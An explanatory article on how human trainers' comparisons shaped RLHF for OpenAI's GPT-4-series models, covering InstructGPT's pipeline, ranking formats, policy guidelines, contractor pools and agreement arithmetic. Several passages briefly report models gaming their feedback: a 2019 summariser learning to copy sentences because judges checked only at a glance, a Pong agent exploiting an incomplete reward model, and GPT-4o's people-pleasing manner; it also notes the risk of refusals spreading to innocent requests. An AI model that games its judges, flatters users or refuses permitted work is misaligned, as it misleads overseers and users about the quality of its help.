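# How human trainers' comparisons shaped the GPT-4-series chat models

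## Where human comparisons enter the training of a chat model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of an AI model's output, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model is then trained to produce output that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4, released in March 2023, and on later models in the GPT-4 series. Most of the judgements are comparisons, in which a trainer (a person paid to judge or write answers for training) reads two or more answers to the same prompt and decides which is better.

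OpenAI described its training procedure in detail for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, but only in outline for GPT-4. Readers therefore have to infer the details of GPT-4's training from InstructGPT's.

### From predicting text to answering a question

In the first stage of training a large language model, called pretraining, the developer trains a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 this way on publicly available data, such as internet text, and on data licensed from other companies, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

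A network trained this way has learned a great deal but is still a poor assistant. If a user asks how to mend a puncture, an answer is a plausible continuation, but so is a series of further questions in the style of a cycling forum, because web pages contain both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They called the prediction objective misaligned because predicting a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

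The developer narrows the gap with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate good answers that trainers have written to a set of prompts. InstructGPT's set had about 13,000 prompts, some from customers of OpenAI's API (the service through which outside programs use its models) and some from the trainers. For the first InstructGPT models, the trainers had to write the prompts as well as the answers, because few customers were then sending instruction-like prompts to GPT-3, the model they were built on.

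Next, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and a trainer ranks them from best to worst. InstructGPT's trainers ranked four to nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking supplied a comparison for every pair of answers in it.

The developer then trains a reward model on these comparisons. The model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that trainers would be more likely to prefer.

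In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model (now called the policy) writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy towards answers that score well, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. InstructGPT went through this stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Here the trainers influence the policy only through the reward model's scores. A developer can afterwards collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the process, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

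Ouyang and colleagues measured what each stage added by asking people to compare the models' answers. From worst to best, the ranking was GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few worked examples placed before the prompt, the model with supervised fine-tuning, and the models with reinforcement learning. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples about 71%. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Much of the difference between a raw language model and a usable assistant therefore came from an amount of human data that is tiny compared with the pretraining text.

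The results for GPT-4 are more mixed. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model and the RLHF model did equally well on average, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. The pretrained model's confidence in an answer roughly matched its chance of being right, but the match was much worse after this later training. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the comparisons from that of the other data used in the later training, so these results describe that training as a whole.

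### Why developers ask for comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning already carries human judgement into the model, but comparisons also let trainers indicate which differences between outputs matter. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued that imitation training does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as using a different synonym from the human writer's. It also pushes the model to reproduce weak demonstrations along with good ones.

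Comparisons are also useful when people cannot demonstrate a task themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not perform it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Similarly, many people who could not write a decent sonnet can tell which of two is better.

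The economic argument for comparisons is that judging is usually faster than writing. This is probably true for short answers, but it is an assumption. In the 2017 experiments, contractors needed three to five seconds for each comparison, but they were watching clips only one or two seconds long, and Christiano and colleagues did not time the same people producing the behaviour by some other means. A trainer comparing two long pieces of legal analysis has to check the claims in both, and it is an open question how much time comparing saves there.

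Scoring each answer on its own would be simpler still, but people use scales differently. One trainer may give a six out of seven where another would give a four, and the same trainer may mark a hard task more leniently than an easy one. In a comparison, the trainer judges both answers by the same standard, so most of this variation should cancel out. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported from early trials that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. Christiano and colleagues had found the same with their clips.

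These are reports of experience, and neither team published a measurement of how much more consistent people are when they make comparisons. Christiano and colleagues ran a related test that replaced the human with the simulator's own reward and trained the reward model on either comparisons or the true scores. Comparisons worked much better for the simulated robots, probably because the scores there varied so widely in size. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The test shows that a model can learn from comparisons alone with little loss, but it can't show that people are more reliable when they give comparisons, since no people took part. That belief, like the belief about speed, also has to hold for the long, expert answers that a chat model now produces.

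A comparison records that one answer was preferred to another, but not by how much or whether either was good. If both answers are wrong, a forced choice still rewards one of them. The contractors in 2017 could mark two clips as equal or decline to compare them, which helped a little.

### From robot clips to GPT-4, 2017 to 2023

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the London laboratory DeepMind, scaled up the existing practice of training machines on human ratings. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, fitted a reward model to their choices, and used it to train the agent while collecting more choices. With 700 comparisons on each robotics task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on the games were more uneven, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the best-known result, a one-legged simulated robot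 learned to do backflips without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. It learned from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

In the same paper, when the team gathered all its comparisons (here, simulated ones) at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had captured part of the goal, and the agent had moved into situations that the early comparisons did not cover. Developers therefore ask trainers for new comparisons as the policy changes.

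Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Trainers picked the best of four continuations of a text. For style, the method needed very little data: after 5,000 such choices, people asked to judge for vivid description preferred the trained model's continuations 86% of the time. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source, yet trainers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The instructions had told trainers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers suspected that some trainers checked for copying because they could do it at a glance. They admitted that the quality trainers had judged did not match the quality they had wanted. This is the first clear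 case in this line of work of a language model learning its judges' habits, in this case their reliance on a quick check.

The 2020 summarising project was largely an attempt to fix earlier problems with collecting human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues stopped collecting judgements continuously and sent them out in large batches, which made quality easier to control. They also taught the trainers how to do the task, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. The resulting dataset held 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback were preferred to the original posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries. The advantage was partly due to the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries.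 Correcting for length lowered the preference by about five points, but the team's larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time.

InstructGPT, in 2022, extended trainers' judgments from one kind of short summary to almost any task. Its prompts were ones that API customers had typed into OpenAI's test page. Nearly half asked the model to generate a piece of text, and most of the rest were questions, chat, or requests to brainstorm or rewrite.

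ChatGPT followed in November 2022, built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. The comparisons now came from conversations. OpenAI said at launch that trainers chatted with the model, developers randomly picked one of its messages and sampled several alternatives, and trainers ranked them. OpenAI repeated this cycle several times. It released GPT-4 four months after ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-4

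In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, computing budget, dataset construction and training method. The public therefore does not know how many comparisons went into GPT-4's RLHF, how many trainers made them, how many answers each trainer saw at once or how large the reward model was.

The system card, the safety document that accompanied the GPT-4 report, outlines the process. OpenAI collected demonstrations and rankings from human trainers, fine-tuned GPT-4 on the demonstrations, trained a reward model on the rankings to predict the average trainer's preference, and then ran PPO against that reward model. InstructGPT was trained in the same stages, and the report's credits include a heading for foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work. It seems safe to infer that the general design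 carried over, but not that the quantities did.

Human comparisons were central to GPT-4's training, but the system card also describes comparisons that no human made. To reduce made-up statements, OpenAI had GPT-4 answer a prompt, list the fabrications in its answer, rewrite the answer without them and check the result, repeating the process up to five times if any remained. If the final check found none, OpenAI added the original and the rewrite to the reward model's training data as a pair, with the rewrite marked as better. It mixed these pairs with comparisons from people, including some about answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false. OpenAI also added a separate reward for correct refusals, given by a GPT-4 classifier that followed written rules, and rewrote some of the reward model's data where the two conflicted.

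OpenAI also used human comparisons to evaluate its models. People who did not know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. Both models had been through RLHF, so the figure mostly measures progress between two generations and provides little evidence of what RLHF contributed.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that the GPT-4 series is aligned using RLHF, and that a key part of RLHF is collecting comparisons in which trainers "rate different ChatGPT responses against each other". OpenAI also acknowledges there that comparing responses gets harder as the mistakes in them become subtler.

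### The GPT-4 series after its retirement

The series includes the original GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.1 with its smaller versions. GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4.1 models date from 2025, so the June 2024 statement does not cover them.

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying subscribers after protests. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had grown attached to the model's people-pleasing manner. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second withdrawal, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini left ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. API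 access did not change at the time.

RLHF predates these models and has very probably remained in use after them. In June 2024 OpenAI was starting to build AI assistance for trainers into its RLHF pipeline, saying it needed to align systems more complex than the ones it had. The plan implies that OpenAI expected to keep asking people for comparisons, but it doesn't show how much weight those comparisons carry in GPT-4o's successors.

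## What a trainer sees and does in a comparison task

OpenAI has not published the form that GPT-4's trainers filled in, so the best guide is the InstructGPT form, which OpenAI released in screenshots along with the labels and instructions.

### Where the prompt and the answers come from

Customers on OpenAI's test page supplied about four in five of the prompts for InstructGPT's rankings, and trainers wrote the rest. Customers saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that began with the same long stretch of text as another prompt, took no more than 200 from any one customer and filtered out personal information. They did not use prompts that customers' finished products sent through the API. The trainers therefore mostly ranked answers to prompts that customers typed while experimenting, which may differ from what those customers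 needed in daily use.

Half of the prompts were 64 tokens (around 50 words) or shorter, and OpenAI capped answers at 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words).

The model can write several different answers to one prompt because it picks each token partly at random. A developer can also mix in answers from different versions of the model.

In the published screenshots, each answer is identified by a letter, with no model name. The trainer also doesn't know who the user was, why they asked or whether the answer worked for them, and has no answer key. OpenAI told trainers to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. About 8% of the training prompts were labeled "ambiguous". Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a trainer's reading of a prompt could differ from what its author meant.

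### Filling in the form

The trainer first rates answers one at a time. The prompt is on the left of the screen and the answer on the right, with a scale for overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

Yes/no labels appear below the scale, and Ouyang and colleagues list eleven. Four record whether the answer fails to follow the instruction, keeps to any limits the user set, contains made-up information, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The other seven cover sexual content, violent content, encouraging violence or self-harm, denigrating a protected group, harmful advice, opinions and moral judgements. OpenAI changed the list during the project. At one stage trainers had to say whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped that label because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

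After scoring every answer, the trainer sees all of them together and ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged trainers to give answers of similar quality the same rank.

OpenAI then splits the ranking into pairs. K answers give K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Every prompt had between four and nine answers, so the whole training set could supply roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. The true number was lower because Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training.

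The reward model's training formula uses only which answer in each pair won. It leaves out the quality score and the yes/no labels, which the researchers used to describe how their models differed. If a trainer ranks an answer last because it invents a fact, the reward model learns that the answer lost, but not why.

### Weighing helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

OpenAI asked trainers to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful answer is clear, doesn't ramble, and addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. A truthful answer doesn't invent details when summarising a text, and it corrects false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say she didn't go to jail, not that the reasons are unclear. A harmless answer avoids insults, sexual or violent content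 that nobody asked for, and bad practical advice.

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues had trainers put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. OpenAI said those last two were what it really cared about.

The instructions OpenAI published, which are the evaluation version, make an exception when one answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loan applications. The trainer should then prefer that answer. If two answers are about equally helpful but have different faults, the trainer should rank the one more likely to hurt the user lower, or mark them as tied if it isn't clear which that is. In borderline cases, trainers should ask which answer they would rather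 get from a customer assistant.

OpenAI put helpfulness first in training because the alternative required teaching the model to refuse some requests, and it had not decided how to do that. Which requests a model should refuse depends on the application, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. OpenAI therefore trained the reward model on rankings made under one set of priorities and evaluated the resulting chat models under another. Given a dangerous request, a trainer following the training priorities would tend to rank a full answer above a refusal, while one following the evaluation priorities would usually rank the refusal higher.

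OpenAI has not said which priorities GPT-4's trainers followed. But it used a separate reward for correct refusals, which suggests that it did not want to rely on general comparisons alone to teach the model when to refuse.

### Ranking four answers to one prompt

Suppose a user types, "Why does the Moon look bigger near the horizon? Answer in two sentences at most." The table shows four invented answers with a trainer's marks. The letters match the order of the final ranking to make the example easier to read.

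| | Answer | Quality (1–7) | Made-up information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It is an illusion, probably because we see the low Moon beside trees and buildings. A photograph shows that it is no bigger than when it is overhead. | 7 | No |
| B | It is an illusion, because we see the low Moon beside trees and buildings. It stays about 384,000 miles away all night. | 5 | Yes |
| C | It is an optical illusion. | 4 | No |
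| D | Air near the horizon works like a magnifying glass and enlarges the Moon. The effect fades as the Moon climbs. | 2 | Yes |

All four answers keep to the two-sentence limit, and none needs a mark for offensive or dangerous content. The example applies the label for made-up information to any false statement. This is broader than its use in Ouyang and colleagues' reported results, which cover tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied.

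A comes first because it is accurate and explains the effect. D comes last because its explanation is wrong. The air slightly flattens a low Moon but does not magnify it.

B and C are harder to order. B gives the Moon's distance in kilometres but labels it as miles, while C is true but explains almost nothing. B still ranks higher under the evaluation instructions, because it is much more helpful and its error is small and harmless. If B had made the same kind of error in the dose of a medicine, C should have ranked higher. A trainer following the training instructions, which put helpfulness first, would have had less reason to hesitate.

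The finished ranking A, B, C, D gives six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D.

### What other formats keep and lose

Developers can also collect these judgements by showing trainers two answers at a time, as Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries. This is the simplest format, but a trainer who sees only A and D provides no information about B and C. Covering all six pairs this way takes twelve readings, whereas a trainer who ranks the four answers together reads only four. With nine answers, comparing every pair takes 72 readings and ranking takes nine. Ouyang and colleagues chose rankings to collect comparisons faster.

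Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, but these give less information than six separate choices would. Once a trainer has placed A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Four answers can be ordered in only 24 ways without ties, while six separate choices can come out in 64 ways. Separate choices can also reveal confusion, since a trainer may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. A ranking can't contain this contradiction, so the developer can't use it to detect that confusion.

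A single mistake in a ranking can also make several comparisons wrong. If the trainer believes the story about magnifying air and moves D from last place to first, three of the six comparisons come out wrong. With nine answers, the same mistake would reverse eight of the 36.

If the trainer picked only the best of the four Moon answers, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the data would record three comparisons, with A beating each of the others, but no ranking of B, C and D.

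Another option is a graded preference, where the trainer picks the better of two answers and marks it as slightly or much better. This would preserve the difference between B's narrow win over C and A's easy win over D, which a plain ranking loses. But one trainer's "slightly" may be another's "much", so the developer has to decide how far to trust the grades.

A developer can also collect separate scores and turn them into comparisons. The scores of 7, 5, 4 and 2 in the example give the same order as the ranking. A trainer who scores generously has little effect on the comparisons, because each one uses two scores from the same person on the same prompt. However, small differences between answers can be lost, and on a seven-point scale at least two of nine answers must tie. Unlike a ranking, scores also show whether the best answer was any good.

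The developer must also decide whether to allow ties. A trainer forced to choose between two equally good answers has to guess, and the reward model is trained on that guess as if it were a considered judgement. InstructGPT avoided this by allowing ties and then discarding them, so a tie between B and C would have left five comparisons instead of six. But discarding ties loses the useful information that two answers are equally good, and it leaves close calls underrepresented in the data.

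### Turning company policy into labels

Whatever the format, trainers need to know what "better" means. OpenAI revised its instructions to InstructGPT's trainers throughout the project, as its researchers gave feedback, found confusing wording and worked out what they wanted to measure.

On 8 May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2024). It intended researchers and trainers to use the Spec as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. It had not yet used the document in this form, although it had based parts of it on earlier RLHF documentation. The Spec came out fourteen months after the original GPT-4, so the published version cannot have guided the comparisons behind that model, but some of the older guidance it drew on may have.

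The draft contained three broad objectives, six rules and a set of defaults for the model's manner, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*. The objectives were to assist developers and users, benefit humanity and reflect well on OpenAI. The rules included obeying the law and protecting privacy. The defaults included expressing uncertainty and not trying to change anyone's mind.

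A trainer applies such a policy by deciding which of two answers fits it better. In the Moon example, the default on uncertainty is another reason to rank A above B, because A uses "probably" for an explanation that scientists still debate. The third objective could lead a trainer to prefer an answer that avoids embarrassing OpenAI, so the company's interests, as well as the user's, can affect the comparisons.

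Changing the policy can reverse a label. If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the 2024 draft allowed the model to reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. InstructGPT's instructions told trainers to favour answers that refuted a false premise, so the same reply would probably have lost to a plain correction. The reward model would receive only the winning and losing answers, not the rule used to choose between them. If a developer keeps old comparisons after changing the rules, its reward model learns from comparisons made under both policies.

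OpenAI updated the document on 12 February 2025, according to a note later added to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Another edition is dated 27 October (OpenAI, 2025). It also covers assistants that act on a user's computer, and gives the example of a model that deletes every file when the user asks it to clean up the desktop. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior".

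Companies that supply trainers also write guidelines. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, which is not an OpenAI document, tells trainers to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and then explain the ranking. InstructGPT's training instructions also put helpfulness first. The written explanation gives the developer the trainer's reasons, which a ranking alone leaves out.

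### Project Lily in 2026

Leaked documents give a more recent view of OpenAI's work with human judges. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT prompts and judging answers to them.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The prompt sometimes appears below a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, such as what they have used it for and where they may live. The contractor doesn't see a username. OpenAI runs the text through a filter that removes personal details, but admits that some get through.

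The contractor then writes a summary of what the user wants, and rates and critiques a set of answers. The ratings run from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. InstructGPT's form had the same range. A developer could turn these ratings into comparisons, but it is unclear whether OpenAI does.

When two trainers disagree about an answer, as InstructGPT's did, they may have different standards or may have understood the prompt differently. The written summaries of the user's intent could help OpenAI tell these cases apart, and the stored information about the user should make that intent easier to guess.

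Cox reports that the project's guide describes an excellent response as helpful, accurate, clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Much of the more specific guidance is about manner. Contractors mark down flattery, patronising language, too many emojis and stock AI phrasing, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. They also mark down answers in which ChatGPT describes itself as if it were human. ChatGPT may say that it found information, but not that it likes to do something "as a chef" or that it knows how an experience feels. One contractor complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, which would make ratings from different weeks hard to combine.

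The prompts do not represent all ChatGPT users equally. Tom's Hardware notes that the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations for improvement is on by default for consumers but off for Business, Enterprise and education customers. Some people may not know that a contractor can read what they type. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users this, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) found that, on OpenAI's projects more broadly, other contractors check the work, partly to catch people who used AI to do it.

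According to The Insider's Russian-language report on the leak, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the documents do not name the model that OpenAI is training this way. OpenAI had removed the GPT-4 series from ChatGPT months before the report appeared, so Project Lily is better evidence of how OpenAI trained models in 2026 than of how it trained GPT-4.

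The guide calls for accurate answers, but the contractors flag only obvious factual mistakes. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks facts. If contractors rated the Moon answers this way, many would probably miss that B gives the distance in the wrong unit. Some might also accept D, because its mistake is a common belief and its tone matches the guidelines.

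## Who the trainers are and how often they agree

OpenAI's researchers knew InstructGPT's trainers well enough to discuss hard cases with them in a chat room. By September 2026, some OpenAI projects could include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document Cox obtained. Trainers often disagree about which of two answers is better, and it is much harder to find out why when there are ten thousand of them.

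### InstructGPT's forty contractors

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test. They flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked for these topics and groups because it wanted a team with wide coverage but could not legally hire by demographic group.

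The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers on both the flags and the rankings, and six out of seven for the written replies. A test like this selects people who already judge as the researchers do, which makes the labels more uniform but can't remove mistakes that the researchers also make.

Nineteen of the trainers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Three-quarters were under 35, the numbers of men and women were similar, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. They generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, although some found the work repetitive. Fewer than half the team replied, so happier trainers may be over-represented.

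OpenAI kept the team of trainers small so that its researchers could stay in close touch with people who did the job full time. Trainers were generally supposed to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. On the earlier summarising project, Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush. They also had more than one labeller answer the same question about 10–20% of the time, and dismissed the worst performers.

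### Larger pools and paid specialists

OpenAI has not said who compared answers for GPT-4. The best-known report about its contractors from that period, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, appeared in January 2023, two months before GPT-4, and concerns a different job. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to an outsourcing firm in Kenya, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). Workers there labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a content filter for ChatGPT. The lowest-paid took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). Because they were labelling toxic text rather than choosing the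 better of two chat answers, their pay does not show what the trainers who compared answers earned.

More is known about Google's raters. For a Guardian report in September 2025, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's Gemini chatbot. The sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduced the report in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. GlobalLogic had 25 "super raters" in 2023, including people with specialised knowledge such as physics PhDs, and later had almost 2,000. Layoffs then cut the total number of raters, super and ordinary, to about 1,500. Pay started at $16 an hour for ordinary raters and $21 for super raters. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across all its contractors. The Nation (2025) attributes that number to one person who works with the raters, and Google has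 not published its own.

Agencies hire some of OpenAI's contractors in 2026 for their expertise. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor, which told him it recruits people for their "expertise and judgement". IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that some assignments have paid more than $50 an hour. That is more than twice the super raters' starting rate, but the two figures come from different companies and years, and the $50 figure applies to only some jobs.

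Better-paid work can still be insecure. The sociologist Casilli told the news agency AFP that most data labellers are freelancers or on short contracts and have none of an employee's protections (*New Report by AFP*). A trainer who leaves after a few weeks takes with them what they learned about applying the guidelines.

### How often two people choose the same answer

The usual check on comparisons is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so a rate of 50% means the labels carry no information.

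| Study | Who was compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Trainers who produced the training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened trainers who produced none of it, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
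| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with each other, on the training data | 72% |

The study designs differ. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison in which either person had no preference, which raises the agreement rate because people disagree most on close calls. Their two figures involving researchers come only from pairs of summaries written by a single model. Across the whole project, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

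The researchers defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, but they agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which left little room for a labeller to agree with them more often. When the researchers discussed a comparison first, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have corrected oversights, or less confident researchers may have deferred to more confident ones.

In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the unscreened trainers agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did. This doesn't show that screening made the team worse, because agreement can rise without better judgment. The unscreened trainers may have had easier comparisons, or they may have shared a simple habit, such as preferring the longer answer.

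*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest figure to an agreement rate for a recent dataset. It studied MultiPref, a 2025 collection of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, some of them experts in the subject, and estimated their average reliability at 0.646. A perfect score is 1, and someone guessing among the three possible labels (first answer, second answer or tie) would score about 0.33. The figure measures people against an estimated true preference, so it isn't comparable to the agreement rates in the table. It does suggest that disagreement persists even when some of the people are experts.

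### What 73% agreement implies

An agreement rate can be turned into an estimate of accuracy if one is willing to make three assumptions: every comparison has a right answer, all trainers are equally accurate, and one trainer's mistakes do not depend on another's. Call the chance that a trainer is right p. Two trainers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

and p is about 0.84. In 100 comparisons, both trainers would be right on about 70, both would be wrong on about 3, and they would split on the other 27. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, because two people who are usually wrong agree exactly as often as two who are usually right.

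If three such trainers vote, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

Five votes would bring this to about 97%, but few projects pay for the extra votes. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one trainer each to save money, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same so they could collect more comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues gathered enough shared comparisons to roughly test the arithmetic. One labeller matched a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers did so 77% of the time. If labellers and researchers are all about 83% accurate, the formula predicts 78% for the majority choice.

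The match is good, but it does not show that the majority was right. The predictions would be the same if neither summary in a pair were really better and one were just more popular, with 83% of people preferring it.

If people were unanimous on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree 72% of the time. Voting would not help, because the majority of three random choices is also random. The rise to 77% is evidence against this extreme case, at least for short summaries.

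Shared mistakes do more damage than independent ones. If one comparison in ten contains an error that fools every trainer, like the Moon answer about magnifying air, the trainers agree on all of those comparisons and are wrong on all of them. To keep overall agreement at 73%, they must agree on 70% of the others, which makes each trainer right on about 82% of the others and 73% of the whole set. A majority of three is then right 82% of the time instead of 93%, and adding more votes can't raise that above 90%. The agreement rate is 73% with or without these shared mistakes, so a developer can't use it to detect them.

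### Three reasons for a split

One trainer might rank Moon answer B, which explains the illusion but gets the distance wrong, above C, which is true but explains almost nothing. Another might rank C higher. The second trainer may have clicked without reading, or may have read both answers carefully and cared more about accuracy than explanation. They may also have had no preference until they had to choose, and might choose B tomorrow.

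The reward model receives the same data whether trainers disagree because of carelessness, different values or the lack of a settled preference, but each cause needs a different remedy. A developer can catch or remove careless trainers. If the trainers' values differ, the developer has to decide whose values to follow. If there was no settled preference, the developer may need to ask a better question or discard the comparison.

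Showing trainers the same pair again after a few weeks would help separate these causes. Someone with firm values should choose the same way twice, while someone careless or undecided often won't.

### Careless work and the conditions behind it

Cox's sources describe several kinds of careless work, including using AI to do the task. One contractor said people on OpenAI's projects do this "all the time" and lose their jobs for it all the time. Another contractor, who had been dismissed, said they felt no joy in the work and had "just needed a little boost". Mercor said its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

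The contractors who check other people's work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and tasks finished very quickly. The first two clues require written text, so speed may be the only clue when a trainer ranks answers without writing a critique.

Trainers' use of AI is also hard to detect by measuring agreement. Two trainers who ask the same chatbot the same question will tend to get the same verdict, including the same mistakes, so they may look more reliable than honest colleagues. The comparisons would then partly record a model's preferences instead of a person's.

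Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or picked the worst answer on purpose. They doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, but added that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", according to the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia.

The earlier arithmetic supports the doubt if such people are rare. If one trainer in a hundred always picked the worse answer and the others were right 84% of the time, the share of correct labels would fall to about 83%. If one in ten did, it would fall to about 76%. Nobody has published the true proportion. Cox's article draws on four contractors' accounts and some internal documents, which establish that both AI use and sabotage happen, but not how often.

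Careful people can also produce bad labels when rushed. One of Google's raters told the Guardian that her limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words each, sometimes more. At 250 words a minute, reading two such answers takes four minutes, which leaves eleven to check every claim in both and choose between them. Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said her managers first told her to put quality before speed, then two months later told her to "just get the numbers done".

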